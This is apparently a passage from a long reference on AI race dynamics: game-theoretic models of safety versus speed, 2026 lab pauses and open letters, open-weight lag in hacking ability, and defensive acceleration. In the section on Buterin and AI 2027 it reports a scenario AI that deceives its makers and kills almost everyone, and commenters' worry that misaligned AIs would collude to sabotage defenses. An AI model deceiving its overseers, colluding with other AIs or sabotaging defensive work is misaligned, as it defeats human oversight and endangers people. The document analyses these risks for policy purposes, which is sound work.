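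Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford safety of at most Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more. Otherwise the probability of disaster is:

1 − Δ/e

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can raise its safety only to 40% before the follower would gain by overtaking it, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could overtake by cutting its safety to 20%, but that would be worth 0.2 to it, no more than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). The leader's expected value is 0.4. Both teams know these odds, and neither can improve its position by being more careful.

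A larger lead or less enmity leaves more room for caution. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.25 lowers the chance of disaster to 20%.

The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that safety precautions always slow development, although some also improve the product, and that only the first powerful system matters. If finishing second were worth nearly as much as finishing first, teams would have much less reason to skip precautions.

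### What the racers know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues also compare races that differ in what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters a lot and cutting corners gains little. The chances of disaster below come from the paper's formulas with μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
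|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% | 44% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% | 45% |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team then cannot tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race, and usually such a cut would not. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win. When every team knows the capability of all the others, even a strong leader takes risks if a rival is close behind.

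Private information is usually safer than full information, but the reverse can hold when capability matters little and enmity is low. For two teams, with the importance of capability (μ) and enmity (e) both set to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% when each team knows every team's capability and 78% when it knows only its own.

Adding teams usually raises the risk, as the table shows. But when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, more teams can lower the risk, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five.

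These results suggest that public rankings of AI models may add to the pressure to race by showing developers how close their rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they would need for any agreement to slow down.

### How defenses can change the race

The paper does not consider what happens if the teams can partly withstand a disaster. The following extension, which is this reference's own, adds that possibility. It assumes that:

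- after a disaster, each side keeps a share d of the value of a success
- both sides know this
- defenses cost nothing and change neither the lead nor the enmity
- the leader chooses the highest safety it can afford.

If the follower overtakes with safety of just under s − Δ, its expected value is now:

(s − Δ) + (1 − s + Δ)d

If it lets the leader win, its expected value is:

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)d

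Subtracting the second from the first leaves se − (1 − d)Δ. Overtaking pays if this is positive, so the highest safety the leader can afford is:

(1 − d)Δ/e

With Δ = 0.2, e = 0.5 and d = 0.25, the level of safety the race allows falls from 40% to 30%, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 70%. The winner's expected value is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475, up from 0.40 without defenses. If both sides had kept safety at 40%, it would have been 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, so the reduction in safety cancels half of the defenses' benefit.

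The formula holds only while d is at most 1 − e. Above that, the follower would need less than zero safety to win, so the leader can always keep safety at Δ, here 20%, and still win.

Who has the defenses also matters, because the leader's safety depends on how tempted the follower is to overtake, and only the follower's own defenses affect that temptation.

| Who has defenses | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected value | Follower's expected value |
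|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Leader only | 60% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Follower only | 70% | 0.30 | 0.325 |
| Both sides | 70% | 0.475 | 0.325 |

A leader benefits from its own defenses but is worse off when the follower has them. A country outside the race that has no defenses faces a greater chance of disaster. In a race that was fairly safe to begin with, defenses on both sides can leave the leader worse off. With a lead of 0.4, the leader's expected value falls from 0.80 to 0.70.

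Defenses against an accident and defenses against a rival's victory have opposite effects. A country that could resist domination by a rival with powerful AI has less to fear from losing, which lowers e. If defenses set d at 0.25 but also lower e from 0.5 to 0.3, the level of safety countries can maintain rises to 50% and the chance of disaster falls to 50%, which is lower than it would be with no defenses.

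There is no evidence yet that governments or companies take more risks with AI because they expect to survive a disaster. Any such effect is probably small for now, since hospital backups and spare equipment would preserve little after a true catastrophe. But a country that prepares to survive an AI disaster while continuing to race gives its rival a reason to worry.

### What developers said and did in 2026

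Developers described this pressure themselves in 2026. On June 4, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which warned that AI systems might soon build their own successors with little human involvement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code.

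Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a pause but did not promise to pause alone. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports that the company would slow down only if other leading laboratories verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) quotes its condition that well-resourced laboratories "in multiple countries, agree to stop under the same conditions". Lawfare quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

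Anthropic had an interest in this position. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes the company as one of the fastest-moving at the frontier, and a joint pause could preserve its place there. Anthropic had also filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing the week before. Still, its description of the incentives matches the model, in which a leader that becomes completely safe on its own loses the race.

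On July 28, 2026, employees of several competing companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that AI progress might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country faced strong pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

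Fortune (2026) reports that the letter had more than 1,200 signatures by the next day, and Willison gives a total of 1,324 by early August. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by July 28, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. These percentages are rough because the count uses LinkedIn for the size of each company, but the signers were clearly a minority. Almost none of the prominent signers came from SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI.

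Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticized the letter as far too mild. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also doubted that security measures or oversight could contain a superintelligence that was improving itself. Other critics feared that any international control of AI would lead to tyranny. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

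Soares is right that the letter says little about extinction, which some of its signers consider a real possibility. But the milder wording probably attracted more signers. It also allowed people who thought a slowdown was premature, but wanted the means to carry one out, to sign.

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had slowed down alone. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had paused one kind of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. The paused work was preparing models for release. OpenAI was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* quotes a company statement saying that it would use smaller runs in the meantime to assess how its models behaved.

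Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused development over safety for the first time after finding that Astra, then unreleased, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's own policy required a pause at that level. Anthropic initially said that its safeguards already prevented the misbehavior that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Fortune, 2026).

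These decisions show that some unilateral restraint is possible despite competition. Neither company waited for an agreement, although both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. But the pauses were short and partial, and they helped the companies secure their own systems. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within weeks. A company that is months ahead can lose two weeks and stay ahead, but stopping for a year would be much riskier.

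### Slowing down alone

A party that wants to leave the race can slow down and accept that it may lose. Armstrong and colleagues do not work through this case, but it can be calculated from their payoffs. Suppose the leader in the first example commits to complete safety. The follower can then win with any safety level below 80%. If it cuts safety only as much as it must to win, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 20%. The leader's expected value is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the same as it would get from racing.

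The outcome is much worse if the follower does not notice or believe that the leader has slowed down. The follower may then keep its safety at 20%, the level it needed to threaten the leader. In that case, the chance of disaster rises to 80%, and the leader's expected value falls to 0.1. Slowing down alone can therefore be a great help or a serious mistake, depending on what the rival can see.

The commitment is also hard to keep. Once the follower has relaxed to 80%, the leader could win with 99% safety, and the corner-cutting could start again. A law requiring safety tests would be harder to abandon than a company's promise.

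Much of the competition is between American companies, and the US government could bind all of them by law without another country's consent. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September because he saw it and OpenAI racing each other towards self-improving superintelligence. A common rule would reduce the pressure American companies put on each other to race, but not the pressure from abroad.

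The rule might also slow them down less than its opponents fear. Abiri, a law professor, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and attract investment. But much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation, and a rule that stopped a dangerous training run would cause some delay.

A party can also reduce how much everyone has to give up for safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards kinds of AI where developers gain little by cutting corners. Rendall and colleagues add that a country can give its safety methods away, because no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

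Safety research is the most attractive of the unilateral options, since it can help even if the rival keeps racing. But racing leaves less time for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if progress becomes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Many safety methods also work by revealing when a system is too dangerous to use, which achieves little if the developer feels unable to stop.

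### The case for winning

Another option is to win the race, which the policy analysts McBride and Thierer prefer as a route to safety. Many American officials agree. Axios reports that in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause "because the Chinese won't pause" and said that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose argument Rendall and colleagues discuss, claimed in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead in AI could give up part of it to work on safety when the most dangerous period arrived. The country could also use its position to establish international safety rules. If it held back, he warned, an authoritarian rival might win and use superintelligence to make its rule permanent.

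The model gives this argument some support, because a larger lead allows more safety. But it leaves doubt about whether the lead would last and whether the leader would use it for safety.

Abiri reports that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect theft of models to keep leads small. They put AI companies at level two or three on a common five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level five would stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A rival can also learn from a model's answers without stealing the model. These points are weaker if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because a lead of a few months could then become decisive.

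Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has sought global AI dominance but shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would pursue the intended goals. A government that has spent years describing delay as defeat may also struggle to justify a delay later.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that winning the race would be dangerous even with a secure lead. They grant the usual reason for racing, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and draw three consequences from it.

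The first is war, since rivals would have the motive for sabotage or attack described earlier. Good security would make an attack more likely, because rivals might refrain if they could steal the results, but with poor security the leader would lose its lead. Katzke and Futerman think a project could avoid serious danger of war only if rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know how far it had progressed, or believed they could win themselves. They consider the first condition inconsistent with the reason for racing, because a rival that does not understand the stakes is not racing. A project of that size is unlikely to keep its progress secret, and if rivals believe they can win, the race is so close that nobody has time to be careful.

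The second consequence is loss of control. An advance large enough to overwhelm every other military would probably have to come very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways to control the system. If the system could defeat the world's armies, its own country could not defeat it either.

A third danger is that, even if the builders kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would gain as decisive an advantage over their own country as over its rivals. They could use that advantage to establish a dictatorship, even in a democracy that had joined the race to protect itself from foreign dictatorships.

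Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion and add dangers that would continue after a victory. AI might speed up military decisions until leaders had no time to correct a false alarm. People might also hand more and more power to obedient AI systems because their competitors were doing so. Solving the technical problem of alignment would not remove either danger.

A supporter of winning the race can reply that the dangers are no smaller if the rival wins. Katzke and Futerman illustrate why this reply is persuasive. Suppose American leaders expect a 10% chance of losing control if they build a superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, a government that cares only about its own survival will build. But it would hold back if it put the chance that China would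 build below 10%, so the decision depends heavily on what it believes about China.

### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders do not speak in public as if trying to get there first. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of this race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of its promoters are technology companies, which benefit from looser rules and government support.

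In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum gave further reasons to doubt that there was a race: governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either. It has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips and has allowed the sale of Nvidia's powerful H200 to China under some conditions.

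This evidence is not decisive, since a secret programme would be hard to see. Chinese companies also compete hard whatever their government intends, and American developers feel that pressure when a cheap Chinese model performs almost as well as theirs. But the strongest argument for racing relies on fear of a state that seeks permanent dominance, not of companies that want to sell good products.

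If China is not racing, an American race could lead it to start. Its leaders would see the United States trying to win and hear that the winner will dominate the world. The prediction that China would never hold back would then come true partly because Americans had acted on it.

### When winning is dangerous too

The race is usually pictured as what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off if neither raced, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how this picture changes as they take the dangers into account. Their numbers only rank the outcomes for a state, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

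| Outcome | Usual view | Counting the dangers of a race | Also doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, if its rival holds back, a state does equally well whether it races or not. This is an improvement, but racing is still better if the rival races, so restraint is not yet the better choice.

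The case for restraint therefore also depends on the authors' other claim, that a state's own choice affects its rival's. Suppose, treating the numbers as real values, that the rival has a 60% chance of holding back if the state holds back, but only a 20% chance if the state races. Holding back is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. If the rival were equally likely to hold back either way, racing would be the better choice.

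Katzke and Futerman go further and make racing alone clearly worse than mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma, a type of game they take from Jervis. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. As with the two dike owners, each state wants to hold back if it expects the other to, but both can get stuck in the worse outcome.

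A state needs only partial trust in its rival to justify holding back. If it believes that its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. The threshold is low because a race is so bad in this example. If racing alone were worth 9 and a mutual race 5, the state would need to be 83% sure that its rival would hold back.

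In the Armstrong model, both teams also know that winning may end in disaster, yet they race. But the danger in this model comes entirely from haste, so a team with no rival could take its time and succeed with complete safety. If one side stopped, the other would still want to build, only more carefully.

In a trust dilemma, building is dangerous even without haste. Suppose the present, without superintelligence, is worth 0.5 to each state on the model's scale. If an unhurried builder had a 90% chance of building it safely, building alone would be worth 0.9, and each state would be tempted to break a promise to hold back. If the best possible chance were 40%, building alone would be worth 0.4, and each state would prefer to wait, provided its rival also waited.

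Leaders therefore have to judge whether a careful winner would be safe, and they currently disagree. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Bessent said the same month that the danger of falling behind China outweighed all other dangers. If American officials think like Bessent while Chinese leaders think like Hubinger, Chinese restraint will not lead the United States to hold back, and fear of an American victory may push China to race after all.

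Each side also has to know that the other sees the danger. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it helps people see that others share their concern. A government can help by letting foreign experts examine its most worrying test results, though a rival may still distrust them.

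## How much time unilateral defenses buy

A country that cannot persuade its rivals to slow down may still be able to postpone the harm. Some defenses delay the spread of a dangerous capability. Chip controls, for example, can do this by keeping small groups from training their own models. Other defenses use the delay to prepare hospitals and water companies while only a few developers have the capability. Backups and stockpiles can also let a country survive the first incidents, so that it learns from a small attack before it faces a large one.

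### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

The best models get more expensive to train, but any given level of capability soon gets much cheaper to match, as happened with GPT-3. A government can therefore track the most powerful systems by monitoring a few very large data centres. Stopping novices from using AI to make smallpox gets harder every year, because the government would have to keep a fixed level of capability away from everyone.

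Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that real nuclear controls have been enormously costly and were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

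Toner was responding to Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely. She would accept a delay, and suggests two ways to gain more time to prepare. Developers can keep a new capability private for months or years before anyone releases an open-weight equivalent. They can also forecast dangerous capabilities better, for example by measuring how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen, so that preparations start sooner.

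Governments could use the time to train infrastructure operators, build the best available AI into defensive software and plan for recovery from major cyberattacks. Against biological threats, they could expand the stockpiles described earlier to include vaccines that work against many pathogens. A country can do most of this without anyone else's agreement.

Toner does not promise that the buffer will be enough. A new technique might suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would end the buffer. She also doubts that societies could cope with several new threats within a few years. She excludes loss of control from her argument because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

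### How far open-weight models trail

The length of the buffer depends largely on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones, whose parameters the developer keeps private.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
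| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The latest of these estimates, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* examined its predecessor, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks and some longer challenges, such as a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the simulated network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier.

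AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the buffer was shrinking by its tests. Epoch AI uses different tests, so its later figure does not show that the buffer has grown again. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

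Six months is not long for defenders. If organisations take about three months to install a fix, as Moody's found, they have only three more to find the flaw, write the fix and test it. Attacks also get cheaper in the meantime. AISI compared Anthropic's Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, on tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, each task cost $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro, although actual computing costs may differ.

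### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic tried to use such a gap in 2026. On April 7, it announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not offer it to the public. Nolan (2026) reports that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely, and gave it to a group of technology and security firms to strengthen their defenses. Anthropic could do this without any other developer's agreement.

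Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more.

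Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, reports that about 50 partners, who mostly searched their own code, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. A new release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

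Open-source projects moved more slowly. By the same date, their maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to send fewer reports. Many of the reports were recent at the time, but the backlog was still large in November.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Maintainers had also patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. The totals therefore exaggerate how much the extra time improved security, although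 Mozilla's 271 repairs are a substantial result.

It is hard to say how long the head start lasted. AISI dates OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another model with a large jump in hacking skill, to the same month, and Epoch AI notes that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. The head start may have been only weeks against attackers who could get past OpenAI's safeguards, but it was longer against those who needed an open-weight model. With a lag of six to seven months, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would be due between early October and early November 2026. That is a rough guess, since AISI warned that open-weight models might not reproduce the latest jumps on the same schedule.

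Anthropic has kept some restrictions on its newer models. In November, it released one underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2, which is generally available with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5.2, which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use.

Some of the repairs also created new openings. Epoch AI reported on October 29 that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The attacks would have required only one click from a victim. The developer Simon Willison supported the restricted release in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), and the case for it seems good. But organisations with their own code and paid staff gained the most, while a hospital abroad gained only from the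 updates that reached it.

### The case against relying on defense alone

A few months are useful against a problem that defenders can eventually solve. The argument that unilateral defense cannot replace agreements among rivals concerns dangers that remain. It has four premises:

1. Some dangers are out of reach of any defense that a party can build alone.
2. Each year, these dangers leave the party with some risk of a disaster.
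3. The yearly risks accumulate, so a disaster becomes likely in the long run.
4. Only restraint by other parties can lower the yearly risk.

If all four are true, a party needs the others to hold back, however good its own defenses are.

The evidence on escaped systems and reckless deployments supports the first two premises, at least with today's technology. The third is less certain. The earlier formula for several independent parties also works for several independent years. With a yearly risk of r, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is:

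1 − (1 − r)^n

A constant risk of 2% a year gives a cumulative risk of about 45% over 30 years. The result is very different if the yearly risk changes, as these invented cases show.

| Yearly risk | Total after 10 years | Total after 30 years | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 2% and grows by a twentieth each year | 22% | 74% | 100% |
| Stays at 2% | 18% | 45% | 100% |
| Stays at 1% | 10% | 26% | 100% |
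| Starts at 2% and falls by a tenth each year | 12% | 18% | 18% |
| Starts at 2% and halves each year | Under 4% | Under 4% | Under 4% |

In the last case, the yearly risks are 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on. The chance of at least one disaster cannot exceed their sum, which is 4%. The party would therefore probably never suffer the disaster, even though its yearly risk may never reach zero.

An annual risk can also fall forever and still add up to near certainty if it falls too slowly. Suppose the risk each year is 2% divided by the number of the year, so it is 2% in the first year, 1% in the second and about 0.67% in the third. The total will eventually pass any level short of 100%, but it grows so slowly that it is only about 8% after 30 years and 14% after a thousand. A government might reasonably accept that risk.

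Even a defense that only halves a constant risk buys time. If it cuts the risk from 2% a year to 1%, the cumulative risk takes 30 years to reach 26% instead of 15.

Whether the risk falls depends on attackers and careless developers as well as defenders. Suppose a dangerous event happens abroad once every ten years on average, and a fifth of these events get through a country's defenses. The country's risk is then about 2% a year. If cheaper AI makes the events 50% more frequent every year, the country has to cut the share that gets through by a third each year to keep the risk at 2%. If it halves that share every year instead, the total risk over all time is about 8%.

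The third premise therefore fails if defenses keep improving fast enough to stay ahead of the threats. The fourth fails too, because the country would then be lowering the risk by itself. But both premises still hold if defenses cannot reduce part of the risk. If that part were 0.5% a year, it would add up to 14% over 30 years.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the most developed argument that defenses can advance faster than threats. His essay "My techno-optimism", a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen, calls for speeding up technologies that protect more than they threaten, an approach known as defensive acceleration (Fortune, 2023).

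He later applied the idea to "AI 2027", a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one ending, an AI that has deceived its makers uses quietly spreading biological weapons to kill almost everyone in 2030. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install air filters and sensors in buildings.

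A disease spreads when each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out when that number falls below one. In his biological example, Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, instant testing threefold, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it 18-fold. A case of measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects perhaps 15 people in a population without immunity. With all three defenses, each case would infect fewer than one person on average.

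These factors are guesses, and they can be multiplied together only if the measures don't overlap and nearly everyone adopts them. Buterin admits that the measures would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones or every biological weapon. But he thinks an imperfect defense can still work. An AI system that already holds a powerful position has much to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

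Buterin is even more optimistic about software. An attacker would have the advantage at first if only they had an AI that was very good at finding flaws, but once developers have such tools too, they can find the flaws before they release a program. The early numbers from Project Glasswing fit this for companies that own their code. Against AI systems that manipulate people, he proposes personal AI assistants that run on a user's own device and warn of deception. Equipping politicians, civil servants and programmers first would be more realistic than reaching everyone.

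He sums up the approach as preferring to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". Such defenses suit a country that has to act alone, because they require neither worldwide surveillance nor cooperation from attackers.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other readers objected that nobody in the scenario has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, so the personal assistants could not be trusted. Kokotajlo also thinks that a six-month lead would probably be too much for the defenders to overcome once AI is improving itself. He would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months.

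Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added that the best AI systems would be building the defenses. If those systems were misaligned and working together, they could make the crucial defenses fail. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against people and divide the gains, in which case having more than one powerful AI would be little protection.

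Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, doubted that people would build defenses early enough. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk users out of delusions they had developed through conversations with chatbots.

Tom Davidson, who studies fast AI progress, partly defended Buterin. He argued that factories and weapons take years to build, so defenders who are six months behind might still have time. He added that human experts could list the most promising defenses themselves and become suspicious if an AI left out a good one. Kokotajlo replied that the company's leaders would probably trust their AI by then, and that a few worried employees could not persuade them that the AI's weak work was sabotage.

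Davidson's point about construction is reasonable, but it helps only if a country can trust whoever designs what it builds. The objections are therefore strongest when the threat is a superintelligence that its owners already trust. Buterin's optimism seems more justified against criminals with open-weight models, because defenders can use better AI than the criminals have. Kokotajlo himself agrees that a slower pace would leave more room for defensive technology.

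Buterin thinks restraint is still needed alongside defense. He would like superintelligence to arrive later, and favors a treaty on the most advanced computing hardware. He also concedes that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. Countries would then need access to strong AI to defend themselves, although the same access would help some attackers.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic named Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

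### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Defenses can improve quickly only if somebody pays for them, and a government racing to build advanced AI may see them as a distraction. Brian Jackson, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that defenses can help a country win. He expects accidents to become a normal part of life as companies connect unpredictable AI agents to complicated systems. He compares the race to a sprint followed by a marathon, in which countries collect the benefits of AI and pay for the damage. A country's success in the marathon depends on how much benefit is left after those costs.

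Jackson describes four futures, from one with occasional small accidents to one in which the damage far exceeds the benefits. In the two middle futures, the damage and the benefits are nearly equal. He shows that a runner-up whose costs are only 5% lower than the winner's can overtake the winner, even after a late start.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits, the winner starts five years earlier, and the runner-up's costs are 5% lower.

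| Winner's yearly cost | Winner's yearly net benefit | Runner-up's yearly net benefit | When the runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $80 billion | $81 billion | After 405 years |
| $96 billion | $4 billion | $8.8 billion | After about 9 years |
| $102 billion | −$2 billion | $3.1 billion | As soon as it starts, or earlier |

In the first row, resilience hardly affects the competition. In the last row, the winner loses money from the beginning, so a country that has not yet started is already ahead of it. The advantage Jackson describes is therefore large only if AI turns out to be nearly as harmful as it is useful.

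Many of his proposals cost little. Companies can limit how fast an AI agent may act and which systems it can enter. Infrastructure operators can keep manual controls, and data centre operators can learn to shut off one customer's misbehaving agent without disconnecting other customers. These measures concern how people use AI more than how they develop it, so a government can adopt them without slowing its own AI programme. Most of them also work before anyone knows whether a criminal, a foreign state or a faulty agent caused the problem.

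Jackson states most of the limits of his argument himself. He sets aside the most extreme dangers and says he is not arguing against prevention. He also sees a weakest-link problem among connected companies. His example holds each country's costs constant over time and gives the runner-up the same benefits as the winner. There might be no marathon if the winner of the sprint could use superintelligence to dominate the others.

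Resilience of this kind reduces the damage from frequent accidents, which is a different problem from a single disaster that ends the competition. That benefit gives a government a selfish reason to build defenses, so they are more likely to exist when an early incident happens. But it is weak evidence that the risk from an escaped superintelligence will halve every year.

### How the time goes to waste

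A delay reduces the long-term risk only if something improves before the delay ends. Suppose a country faces a 2% yearly risk of disaster, and better defenses halve it for ten years, until attackers catch up. The risk would then return to 2% a year, unless rivals had arranged mutual restraint within those ten years, which would lower it to 0.2%.

| Risk in the first 10 years | Risk in the next 20 years | Total over 30 years |
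|---|---|---|
| 2% (no new defenses) | 2% (no restraint) | 45% |
| 1% (better defenses) | 2% (no restraint) | 40% |
| 2% (no new defenses) | 0.2% (restraint) | 21% |
| 1% (better defenses) | 0.2% (restraint) | 13% |

With these invented numbers, ten years of better defenses achieve little on their own, but they make the country much more likely to survive long enough to benefit from restraint. Solving the technical problem of alignment could also lower the later risk, if every developer used the solution. If diplomats and researchers do nothing with the ten years, the defenses will mostly have delayed the danger.

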